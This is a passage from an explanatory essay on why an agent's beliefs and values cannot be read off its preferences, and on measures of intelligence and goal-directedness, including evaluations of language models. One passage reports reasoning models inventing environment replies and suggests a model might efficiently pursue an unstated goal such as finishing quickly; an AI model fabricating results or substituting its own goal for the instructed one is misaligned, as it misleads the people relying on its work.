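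If an agent does satisfy independence, then under some further conditions we can score what happens in each world separately and add up the scores:

value of an act = sum, over all states *s*, of *w*(*s*, what the act yields in *s*).

Without independence, an agent's preferences may not be expressible as such a sum. In the "updateless" decision theory that Dai proposed, an agent can rank "apple if heads, orange if tails" as a single object. He says that an agent choosing the opaque box on this basis has no belief about which of the two worlds is real.

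Even with independence, each score *w* is only one number. To get beliefs and values out of it, we have to write it as a probability times a utility, and many different pairs have the same product.

### When the value of a prize depends on the state

A commenter on Dai's essay described an agent that is indifferent between an apple and a 50 per cent chance of a banana. The agent may like bananas twice as much as apples, but it would also be indifferent if it thought the chance was 20 per cent and liked bananas five times as much. The commenter suspected that changing the numbers this way would cause inconsistencies elsewhere.

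Expected utility theory separates values from beliefs unless the agent's other utilities change too. Suppose a banana arrives only if a delivery van comes today. An agent that gives the van a 20 per cent chance would rather be promised an apple if the van doesn't come than if it does, while an agent that gives it a 50 per cent chance would be indifferent. But the two agents could make the same choices if the value of all fruit depended on whether the van comes.

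| | Probability that the van comes | Apple and banana if it comes | Apple and banana if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tastes | 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Tastes that vary with the van | 0.2 | 2.5 and 5 | 0.625 and 1.25 |

An apple when the van comes contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the top row and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 in the bottom row, and the other products also match. The two agents therefore make the same choice between any two arrangements of fruit.

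Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 doesn't exclude this, though it seems to. Under his axioms, an agent's preferences determine a single probability function only if we add that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and the agent's choices can't confirm that. His axiom of State Neutrality requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and his axiom P4 requires that the size of a prize never affects which event the agent would rather stake it on. The agent with varying tastes satisfies both, because it prefers bananas to apples with or without the van and is indifferent about which event to stake any fruit on.

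In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann put a more serious case to Savage in a letter. A man's wife faces an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. Given a choice between $100 if she lives and $100 if she dies, he picks the first, because money would mean little to him without her. If everything he could buy would matter a quarter as much to him after her death, his choices would imply, by Savage's method, that he is 80 per cent sure she will live.

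The standard remedy is to describe outcomes more fully. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, lemonade is better on a hot day than a cold one, so the outcome should be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage required the agent to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states, including one that assigns lemonade in hot weather to a cold day. Fuller descriptions create more of these contradictory options. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives a more extreme example, an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. An agent who is sure that no act could do this must still judge how good it would be.

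### A farmer with two sets of beliefs

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis used, applies the averaging rule to statements, including statements about the agent's own actions. It therefore avoids impossible options, such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that the theory also doesn't require independence. It instead requires a much weaker axiom, that "A or B" never ranks above both A and B or below both, and an axiom about testing whether two statements are equally probable.

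The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying these and some more technical conditions always fit at least one pair of probability and utility functions, and usually fit many.

Suppose a farmer's next harvest will be good, ordinary or bad. One description of her assigns each harvest a probability of 1/3, with utilities of 1, 0 and −1 respectively. Another describes her as an optimist, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and utilities of 2/3, 0 and −2. In the second description, she thinks a good harvest is three times as likely as a bad one, but a bad harvest would lower her utility, relative to an ordinary one, by three times as much as a good harvest would raise it.

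| News about the harvest | Value with even odds | Value for the optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 2/3 |
| Good or ordinary | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Good or bad | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary or bad | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Bad | −1 | −2 |

The optimist's value for "good or ordinary", for instance, is (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 0) divided by the probability of 5/6, which is 2/5. The numbers differ between the columns, but the order is the same. A farmer who is indifferent between hearing "ordinary" and hearing "not ordinary" may think the two extremes are equally likely and equally far from ordinary, or she may think the good one is more likely but the bad one is further from ordinary.

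To get from one description to the other, set the utility scale so that its average over all possibilities is 0, as it is here. Then choose a number *c* and let

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + *c*U(A)) and U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + *c*U(A)).

Setting *c* to 1/2 produces the optimist. The formula makes welcome news more probable and lowers its utility to compensate, so probability times utility stays the same for every statement. The preference order also stays the same, because U′ always rises when U does. Any *c* works as long as 1 + *c*U(A) is positive for every A, which for this farmer means any *c* between −1 and 1. Setting *c* to −1/2 produces a pessimist, for whom the bad harvest is three times as likely as the good one. The farmer's preferences therefore don't even determine which of the two she thinks is more likely, and her probability for a good harvest could be anything between 0 and 2/3.

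Her probability for an ordinary harvest, however, is 1/3 on every description, because its utility is 0. In general, her preferences determine the probability she gives to any news that is neither welcome nor unwelcome, such as how a coin will land when nothing depends on it. The ambiguity affects exactly her beliefs about things she cares about. It would disappear if her utilities had no upper or lower limit, since only *c* = 0 would then keep every probability positive. But Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks there are compelling reasons why no agent should have such preferences.

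Some of the alternative descriptions look bizarre. *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, by Abram Demski, has a traveller choosing between two paths. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In another, equally likely world, the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5, and the right path to a pleasant village, worth 0.5. Her choice is initially no evidence about which world she is in. If she is equally likely to take either path, the pessimistic transformation with *c* = −1/2 gives the world with the golden city a probability of 2/7 if she goes left and 2/3 if she goes right. She still goes left, but she now treats going left as evidence that she is not in the world with the city.

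A reader objected that someone can't have these probabilities if she knows her choice is independent of the hidden facts. That objection would rule out the description only by using a fact about the traveller's beliefs that her preferences don't contain. Demski accepts that the result is strange, but thinks axioms that exclude it, such as Savage's, are cheating.

Investors already use two descriptions of this kind when they price financial contracts with "risk-neutral" probabilities, as another reader of Demski's essay noted. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, but an extra pound is worth twice as much in a slump. A contract that pays a pound in the slump then costs twice as much as one that pays a pound in the boom. A trader gets the same prices by giving the slump a probability of 2/3 and valuing all pounds equally. People don't take the 2/3 to be the trader's actual belief,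 although the prices alone don't rule that out.

### Why watching the agent learn doesn't help

Evidence can fail to tell the two farmers apart, even though only beliefs should respond to it. Suppose an agronomist rules out a bad harvest. The farmer with even odds now assigns probability 1/2 each to good and ordinary harvests, while the optimist assigns them 3/5 and 2/5. Both still rank "good" above "good or ordinary", and "good or ordinary" above "ordinary".

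Further evidence will not distinguish the two descriptions either. When a Bayesian agent learns B, it ranks any statement A by the value it previously gave to "A and B". The two descriptions already agreed on the ranking of every statement, including those of the form "A and B", so they still agree after the agent learns B, and after each later piece of evidence. Even an observer who saw all the evidence the farmer received and every choice she made could not tell whether she was an optimist.

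### Writing preferences as probabilities

In *Bayesian Utility* (2009), Vladimir Nesov described a change of notation that makes the ambiguity easier to see. Rescale the utilities so that all are positive and their average is 1. The farmer with even odds then has utilities of 3/2, 1 and 1/2. Multiply each by its probability of 1/3, and the results are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. They are positive and add up to 1, so mathematically they form a probability distribution. Nesov tentatively called it "shouldness", and wrote expected utility as a ratio of the two distributions:

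EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A),

where Q is shouldness and P is ordinary probability. A statement is worth more when its share of shouldness is large compared with its share of probability. "Good or ordinary", for example, scores 5/6 divided by 2/3, which is 5/4.

The farmer's shouldness is also the optimist's probability distribution, so the same three numbers measure what matters to the farmer on one description and what she expects on the other. Nesov showed that P and Q can be mixed into a new pair without changing the ranking, as long as the new Q gives the old Q more weight than the new P does. P and Q also update on evidence by the same Bayesian rule. He concluded that P has nothing inherently to do with knowledge, and that choosing an agent's starting probabilities is part of describing its preferences.

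An agent's preferences still limit which probabilities we can assign to it. In Nesov's example, an agent considers *a*, *b* and *c* equally probable, and prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. It must then prefer "*a* or *c*" to "*b* or *c*", whatever the exact utilities. If it has the opposite preference, its probabilities can't be equal. So preferences give some information about beliefs, and Nesov's argument shows only that this information is incomplete.

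Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, represents preferences as probabilities. Instead of a utility function, the model has a probability distribution over what an animal will observe, in which the observations it wants have high probability. For a lizard that wants to be warm, this might be 90 per cent warm and 10 per cent cold. The model also predicts what the lizard would observe after each possible action. It selects the action whose predicted distribution is closest to the preferred one, with a penalty for actions that lead to situations where observations are unreliable.

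The logarithm of a preferred probability acts much like a utility, but the two approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose the lizard can tell warm from cold perfectly, and the model gives warmth a preferred probability of 0.9. One rock would keep the lizard warm 90 per cent of the time and another would always keep it warm. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the rock that is always warm. The model picks the other rock, because it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions, from the preferred distribution. That divergence is zero for the 90 per cent rock and about 0.105 for the one that is always warm. A modeller who doesn't want this result can set the preferred probability of warmth close to 1.

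Active inference still has to treat preferred and predicted distributions differently. If the lizard's preferred distribution followed its experience, as its predictions do, it would come to want cold after a long cold spell. A commenter on Dai's essay argued more generally that a creature that updated its values like beliefs would soon wreck the values evolution had given it. Nesov's shouldness avoids this problem because conditioning on evidence never changes the relative values of the remaining possibilities. Wants can therefore have the mathematical form of beliefs, but an agent still has to protect them from some kinds of learning.

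### Correcting the beliefs and keeping the values

Nesov thought the choice of description was not very interesting, since it doesn't change behaviour. Dai replied that it matters for Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. As Dai describes it, the AI would correct people's mistaken beliefs but be much more respectful of their values, so it has to distinguish the two.

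The farmer's usual seed always gives an ordinary harvest. A new seed gives a good harvest 60 per cent of the time and a bad one 40 per cent of the time. An AI knows these odds and aims to plant whichever seed the farmer would choose if her beliefs were correct. If it uses the even-odds description, the new seed is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, which beats the usual seed's 0. If it uses the optimist's utilities, the new seed is worth 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.4, so the AI should plant the usual seed. The first description implies that the farmer underestimated the chance of a good harvest and the second that she overestimated it, but her preferences before the correction fit both.

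If the AI just tells the farmer the odds and lets her choose, she makes the same choice under both descriptions. Suppose that, starting from even odds, she believes the report and becomes 60 per cent confident of a good harvest. By the transformation, the optimist becomes about 82 per cent confident after hearing the same report, and she too plants the new seed. The descriptions lead to different choices only when someone overwrites the farmer's beliefs directly. But telling her the facts is enough only if she interprets them properly, and whether she does depends on which description we started with. The optimist hears "60 per cent" and believes 82, so she would still need correcting.

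Economists face a similar problem when they combine people's preferences into a policy. Broome discusses the "ex post" approach, which counts people's preferences about final outcomes but not their preferences about risky prospects. Its supporters argue that democracy requires a government to respect what people want, not what they believe about probabilities. Broome thinks there is a strong objection, which is that preferences about apparent outcomes also depend on beliefs about probabilities. A swim with friends looks like an outcome, but how much you want it depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp. How much you mind swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely you think you are to drown, and so on.

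He allows that complete descriptions of a possible world might end this regress, but the farmer's case would still be ambiguous. Even if the three harvests described everything she cared about, her ranking would not determine how much worse a bad harvest was than an ordinary one.

### What could settle the split

Dai suggested a practical reason for using a probability function and a utility function. An agent with two distributions of Nesov's kind has to update both whenever it learns something, whereas an agent with fixed utilities for complete situations has to update only its probabilities. This is a good reason for an engineer, or evolution, to store preferences in this form. But it doesn't favour one pair of probability and utility functions over another, because the optimist also has only one distribution to update and a fixed set of utilities.

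Dai's other suggestion does favour particular probabilities and utilities. If people share the same starting probabilities and trust each other, they can accept an expert's conclusion without going through her evidence again. Dai proposed that natural selection therefore pushed people towards common probabilities and moved as many of their differences as possible into their utilities.

At most one description gives two people the same beliefs, unless one person's utilities are just a multiple of the other's. Suppose the farmer and her neighbours can all be described as having even odds. The transformation shifts each person's probabilities in proportion to that person's own utilities, so after it, neighbours who care about different things no longer agree. There may be no description that gives two people the same beliefs, because the transformation can't remove a disagreement about something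 that neither of them cares about. Dai offered no evidence that evolution worked this way. Even if it did, a description's convenience for communication is a weak reason to think it correctly describes a particular person who disagrees with her neighbours.

The most direct solution is to describe the agent's beliefs separately instead of deriving them from preferences alone. Joyce does this by adding a ranking of statements by how confident the agent is in them, with its own axioms. One axiom is that if X is at least as likely as Y, then "X or Z" is at least as likely as "Y or Z" whenever Z is incompatible with both. With a few more conditions, a 1964 theorem by the mathematician Cesáreo Villegas guarantees that exactly one probability function fits the ranking. For the farmer, a single comparison would be enough. If she is equally confident of a good harvest and a bad one, *c* must be 0,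 and the even-odds description is correct.

Joyce also argues that we should not have expected preferences alone to determine a person's beliefs. If they did, someone with bounded wants could not have an opinion about the relative likelihood of some very good and very bad things, but could acquire one just by caring more. He finds this absurd, since a Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some events unlikely. He adds that rival theories derive a unique set of beliefs from preferences only by assuming an implausibly rich set of options. For any two events, the agent must be able to consider prizes that would be exactly as good if one event happened as if the other did. Aumann's husband, for example, may be unable to think of any amount of money that would be as good after his wife's death as $100 would be if she lived.

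Joyce's axioms restore the separation between beliefs and values by adding a theory of belief to the theory of preference, so anyone applying them also has to find out how confident the farmer is. Elliott (2024), in *Measurement of Subjective Probability*, likewise distinguishes between methods that start from comparisons of confidence and methods that start from choice.

We could ask the farmer how confident she is, but she also chooses her answer, so we have to assume that she knows her confidence and wants to report it accurately. That assumption is usually safe when a farmer is discussing the weather, but less so when she is negotiating the price of crop insurance. Asking her also goes beyond what many economists have traditionally allowed, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they distrust talk of beliefs and desires that a person's preferences can't establish.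 By their standard, there is no fact about the farmer's optimism for us to discover. So far we have also assumed that she maximises expected utility perfectly. If her planning could be at fault too, even more combinations of beliefs and wants would fit what she does.

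## Can intelligence be measured without fixing what the agent wants?

If intelligence is the capacity to satisfy given preferences, measuring it seems to require knowing those preferences, which can be hard to establish, as the farmer example shows. Yet people often judge one agent to be cleverer than another while knowing little about what either wants. Researchers who have tried to quantify such judgements start from the agent's own ranking of outcomes, give the agent many goals and average the results, or ask how well some goal explains its behaviour.

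### Counting the better outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from the agent's own ranking. Take all the outcomes that could have happened, and count those that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it got. The smaller their share of the total, the less likely it is that chance would have done as well. The score, in bits, is

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one).

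An agent scores 10 bits if it gets the best of 1,024 outcomes or the thousandth best of 1,024,000. A score of 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million.

The café agent ranks its three possible outcomes as coffee, then tea, then no drink. If it gets tea, two of the three outcomes are at least as good, so it scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. Coffee would score 1.58 and no drink would score 0. For an agent with the reverse ranking, no drink scores 1.58 and coffee scores 0. So we need to know the agent's ranking to calculate the score from the outcome.

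We also have to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose we list espresso, latte and cappuccino separately, and the agent likes all three equally. Getting any one of them then puts the agent in the top three of five outcomes, which is worth only 0.74 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of proposals like this one, makes the choice explicit by assuming a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Plain counting is the special case in which all outcomes are equally likely by default.

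The formula rewards luck, since the misinformed agent that happens to find coffee at café A scores more than the agent that sensibly went to B for tea. To fix this, Yudkowsky proposes counting plans instead of outcomes and ranking them by expected utility. Going to B is the better of two plans and scores 1 bit, while going to A scores 0. This version requires a full utility function and a set of probabilities. If the agent's probabilities are better than the judge's, the judge will underrate the agent. In an earlier essay, *Optimization*, Yudkowsky says the main sign of this would be that the agent keeps doing better than the judge expects.

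Optimisation power alone isn't intelligence. One reader pointed out that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, usually scores highest if the time and computing used aren't counted. Yudkowsky's answer was to divide optimisation power by the resources used, so he calls evolution stupid by human standards even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly. The economist Robin Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also get people things that were unlikely beforehand. Another reader guessed that he could build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island. His abilities are the same in both places, so the difference in score comes entirely from the constraints.

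Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning optimization that works on many kinds of problem and uses few resources. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", but it leaves open how to weigh one kind of problem against another.

### Kasparov and the volcano

Suppose that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a much weaker opponent. An ordinary observer can't predict his moves, but Yudkowsky argued that an observer who believes Kasparov is brilliant can predict the result. The observer expects the final position to be one of the many that count as wins for Kasparov, and the better they think he is, the more probability they put on those positions.

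Kasparov's skill lets us predict that he will win only because we know he wants to. If he had secretly decided to let a child beat him, the same skill would make his defeat nearly certain. An observer who doesn't know a player's goal has to use some of the evidence to infer it, and only the rest can show how capable the player is.

The inference can go wrong, because there is always some goal that makes an agent look successful. Thirty coin flips have about a billion possible sequences. Whichever one comes up, we could imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to require that assuming a mind shortens our description of events by more than it takes to describe the mind. Specifying which sequence the mind wanted already takes 30 bits, so the assumption saves nothing. Hanson thought that some prior restriction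 on the possible preferences was still necessary, though he noted that this seldom causes trouble in practice.

Sometimes an observer can recognise ability without knowing any final preference. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with flexible cables that superconduct at high temperatures. The cables carry electricity extremely well, whatever the electricity was for. We still need a goal to judge them by, but carrying electricity is an instrumental goal that aliens with many different final preferences could share.

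Another worry is that the score would apply to things with no goals. In an online discussion of these essays, one participant proposed that a goal is an outcome that a system tends to produce. Another objected that volcanoes and protons would then have goals. The first participant accepted this but thought it harmless, because a physical explanation of a volcano is just as simple as one that gives it a goal, and is more informative.

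The objector wanted a firmer distinction and described two robots that paint everything blue. Someone then installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue. One robot presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. If the first robot keeps changing its methods, always in ways that make as many things as possible look blue to people, we have good reason to say that this is its goal.

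Yudkowsky has a similar test, in which it makes sense to talk about a system's goals if we can disturb the system so much that we can't predict its next steps, but can still predict a narrow final result. Kasparov passes because he will probably win a chess game even after his opponent makes a surprising move. Lava from a volcano that meets a wall flows wherever the ground is lowest, so the volcano fails the test. Yudkowsky admits that the test depends on who is observing, since a mind that could model Kasparov's brain in full physical detail might not need to mention his goals.

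### Rewards from every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid choosing a goal by including every goal that a computer program could set. They begin with ten definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others, and take the common core to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In their framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar whenever it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, it should notice and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is, so it has to learn what pays, as a dog learns a trick from treats. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

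Υ(π) = sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so the definition fixes one, called the reference machine.
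- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The formula has no separate term for goals because each environment includes a rule for what it rewards, so the sum over environments is also a sum over goals. For example, rewarding every wrong guess about the same two coins with a dollar would make a different environment.

The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any clever player will have noticed the pattern and will say yes, not knowing that the man shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still think the clever player acted more intelligently. Their weights favour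 that player on average, because a simple pattern usually has a shorter program than the same pattern with a hidden exception.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. Anyone who rejects that weighting needs another unequal one, because infinitely many environments can't all count the same.

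IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score despite its skill at chess, because it can do nothing else. It scores lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The highest score goes to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts by giving each environment a probability in line with its weight, updates on what it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore tries to turn the definition into a practical test.

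The agent's own preferences hardly matter to this score, because Legg and Hutter stipulate that every agent's goal is to maximise reward. An agent that cares only about coffee scores badly in environments that reward tea, even if it understands perfectly well that they do. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that an agent that minimised reward perfectly would get the lowest possible score, although minimising reward is exactly as hard as maximising it. One of the ten definitions that Legg and Hutter started from would avoid this result. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain", and by that standard the perfect minimiser is as intelligent as AIXI.

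### How the reference machine weights the goals

A version with only two environments shows how much the scores depend on the weights. One environment rewards ordering coffee and the other rewards ordering tea, and an agent can earn at most 1 in each. The first agent always orders coffee, and the second always orders tea. The third tries both and then keeps ordering whichever is rewarded, so it loses a tenth of the reward in either environment. The columns give the scores on three reference machines, which differ in how long a program they need to describe each environment.

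| Agent | Coffee 2 bits, tea 3 bits | Coffee 3 bits, tea 2 bits | Coffee 1 bit, tea 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders coffee | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Always orders tea | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Learns which drink pays | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.451 |

The learner ranks first on the first two machines, but the specialists swap ranks between them. On the third machine, the agent that always orders coffee ranks above the learner. The rankings change even though the agents stay the same, because choosing a reference machine amounts to deciding how much each goal counts.

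Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, but they had no elegant way to pick one. Any two machines can simulate each other, so switching between them changes the length of an environment's shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. But a difference of 10 bits changes the environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

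Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be as large as anyone likes in a version of the score that discounts later rewards. In their example, the first action AIXI takes on its usual reference machine leads to no reward for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. If the score instead uses a reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while some other policies score at least 0.99.

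Leike and Hutter also found starting probabilities that make AIXI itself behave foolishly. For any policy that a computer could follow, they give a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives no further reward once it deviates. AIXI will then follow the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because this environment looks exactly like a normal one while AIXI follows the policy. On the original machine, an AIXI with such beliefs can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

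*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent can largely escape this trap if it explores more, for instance by sometimes acting as if a randomly chosen hypothesis were true. Exploring more improves the agent, but its score still depends on the machine.

These proofs use contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. They don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real agents very differently. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One idea is to require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

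### How well a goal explains behaviour

Other researchers measure goal-directedness, which is how far an agent's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of some goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

Their first example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To measure how directed the mouse is towards cheese, we give cheese a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1, and predict its movements with a policy of the form

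probability of an action, proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action).

The number β represents competence. If β is 0, the predicted mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it goes for the cheese more reliably. We choose the β that best predicts the real mouse's moves, which here gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The average natural logarithm of the probability this model assigns to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a model that always assigns each side a probability of 0.5. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

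The result doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, because doubling them halves the best β. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. Perfect success and perfect avoidance therefore get the same score, whereas universal intelligence puts them at opposite ends of its range. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the runaway mouse's score a minus sign.

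If we don't know the agent's goal, we can try every utility function in some class and take the highest score. For a mouse that either gets cheese or doesn't, there are only three goals to try: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent. The score depends heavily on which variables the goal can refer to. If the goal can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score, because we can always say the agent wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. But if the variables leave out something the agent cares about, such as a warm spot the mouse is heading for, the agent will look aimless.

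In a small experiment, researchers calculated the score for agents crossing a grid beside a cliff. As expected, agents scored lower the more often they acted at random. But optimal agents also scored lower when the researchers enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying to reach it. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best explained the agents' routes, the score stayed high, because the agents always headed for the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal explained this well.

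The measure doesn't separate an agent's preferences from its ability. A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time may have a poor sense of smell, or it may have a perfect one and not always want the cheese.

### Ability and the use of it

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has towards a given goal, and measure it as

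GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1 however limited they are, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

The researchers gave language models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10 per cent. To test how well the model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used this agent's average result as the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities.

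For example, suppose that with four blocks a random pair is 15 centimetres tall on average and the tallest pair is 17. The simulation shows that a model with certain measuring errors should reach 16.5, but its towers in the real task average 16.2. The model gains 1.2 centimetres over a random pair, out of the 1.5 expected given its errors, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. A perfect builder would gain 2 centimetres. By that standard the model scores only 1.2/2, or 0.6, and part of the shortfall is due to lack of skill.

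Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions failed at random and a fifth of the replies it received included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task added measuring to all of this. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They used three, four and five blocks, and ran each task and subtask 30 times per setting.

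Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements, although most could estimate heights reasonably well when that was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the measuring and combined tasks, but the difference was too small to be sure. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its raw performance. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. The results don't cover reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies.

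The method assumes that the models did their best on the subtasks. If a model was as careless when estimating a single block as it was on the full task, the method would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also assumes that combining the subtasks takes no further skill. Everitt and colleagues found that their measure differs from the way performance deteriorates over long inputs, which rules out that deterioration as an explanation, but a model may still be bad at handling several tasks at once. A low score also applies only to the goal in the instructions, so a model with a low score could be pursuing a different goal very efficiently, such as finishing quickly.

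*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also raises the concern that failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small language model, navigate grids with walls, and compared its moves with the best route. The model made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

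When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. Because 97 per cent of its moves were still optimal, a score based on optimal moves alone would barely reflect its tendency to move towards the key.

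The researchers also trained small classifiers to read the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the model and its goal were on the grid. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. A wrong move on the real grid can therefore be a sensible one on the model's own map, which would mean that the model was mistaken about the grid rather than uninterested in the goal. Performance scores can't provide this evidence, but the researchers still had to specify which square was the goal.

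### Comparing agents across all goals

We could compare two agents without choosing or weighting goals if one did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens when we include all computable environments. If two policies respond differently to the same history, some environment reproduces that history and then gives the maximum reward forever after the first policy's response and no reward after the second's. Another environment does the reverse. Each policy therefore does better than the other in some environment, so by this standard no agent is better than even one that does nothing.

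All of these measures therefore depend on goals. Optimisation power requires the agent's own ranking of outcomes, universal intelligence averages over goals with weights that somebody has to choose, and the measures of goal-directedness require either a stated goal or a set of candidate goals to search.

But a comparison can hold over a wide range of weights. In the example with two environments, the agent that learns which drink is rewarded ranks first unless one environment has more than nine times the weight of the other, so it ranks first on every machine where the two program lengths differ by no more than three bits. Someone can call it more intelligent than the agent that always orders coffee without deciding which drink matters more, as long as they think that neither matters overwhelmingly more than the other and assume that both agents were trying to earn the reward.

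## Can an observer tell a strange preference from a mistake?

An agent that keeps ordering coffee where only tea earns a reward may be slow to learn, or it may just like coffee. Universal intelligence gives it a low score either way. To tell the two apart, an observer has to infer both what the agent wants and how badly it plans from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both, and argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

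### Five explanations of one routine

In their model, a planner p, with all its skill and biases, turns a reward function R into a policy. The pair explains the agent's policy π if

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never come up. Watching longer can't help, because the observer can already predict everything the agent does.

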